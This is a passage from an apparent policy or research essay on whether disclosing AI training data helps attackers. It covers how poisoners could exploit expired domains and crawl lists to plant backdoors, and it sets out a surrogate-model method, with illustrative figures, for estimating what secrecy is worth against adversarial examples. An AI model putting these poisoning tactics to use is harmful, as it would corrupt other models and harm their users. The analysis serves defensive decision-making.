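Poisoners would gain the most, because they could learn from the summary which sources a developer has used. If a named dataset is a list of web addresses, they can check it for expired domains, and they can use the list of scraped domains to find websites that may be worth targeting before the next crawl. But Carlini and colleagues found expired domains without any such law, because the datasets were already public and popular. The attackers who planted backdoors with a few hundred documents would have needed the summary only to choose where to put those documents.

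### Estimating the value of secrecy

Only the developer has the real training data, so it can measure how much that data would help an attacker. It can train one group of surrogate models on the real data and another on the best substitute an outsider could collect, use both groups to attack the deployed model, and compare the success rates. Each group needs several surrogates to average out chance differences between training runs.

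Suppose a developer trains five surrogates of each kind and builds 1,000 adversarial examples on each. These invented figures show how many fool the target:

| Surrogate's training data | Five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The real data | 62%, 58%, 65%, 60%, 55% | 60% |
| Substitute data | 50%, 54%, 47%, 52%, 57% | 52% |

Keeping the training data secret appears to lower the attack success rate by 8 percentage points. Results vary enough between runs that the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 14 points, so the developer can be fairly sure that secrecy helps, but not how much. More importantly, 52% of the attacks succeed even when the data is secret.

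A developer who makes little effort to collect substitute data will overestimate the value of secrecy, as the PDFrate study may have done. The choice of surrogate matters too. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack from an ordinary surrogate raised hardened models' error rate by 4.6 points, while Fenaux and colleagues raised it by 17.2 points with a hardened surrogate. The developer should therefore try several types of surrogate with both the real and the substitute data, then compare the best results for each. If outsiders can query the model, attackers with either kind of data should get the same number of queries, which will probably narrow the gap. It also helps to record how well each surrogate predicts which examples will succeed.

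The estimate should also account for the chance that the data leaks. If the developer thinks an attacker has a 25% chance of obtaining the data despite secrecy, the expected attack success rate is 0.75 × 52% + 0.25 × 60% = 54%. This reduces the benefit of secrecy from 8 percentage points to 6.

However, publishing the data might lead to a repair. Suppose an outsider with access to the data might find an artefact that the developer's staff have missed, and that removing it would cut the success rate of an attacker with the real data from 60% to 45%. If the probability of this discovery is *r*, the expected success rate after publication is (60 − 15*r*)%, which is below 54% when *r* is greater than 0.4.
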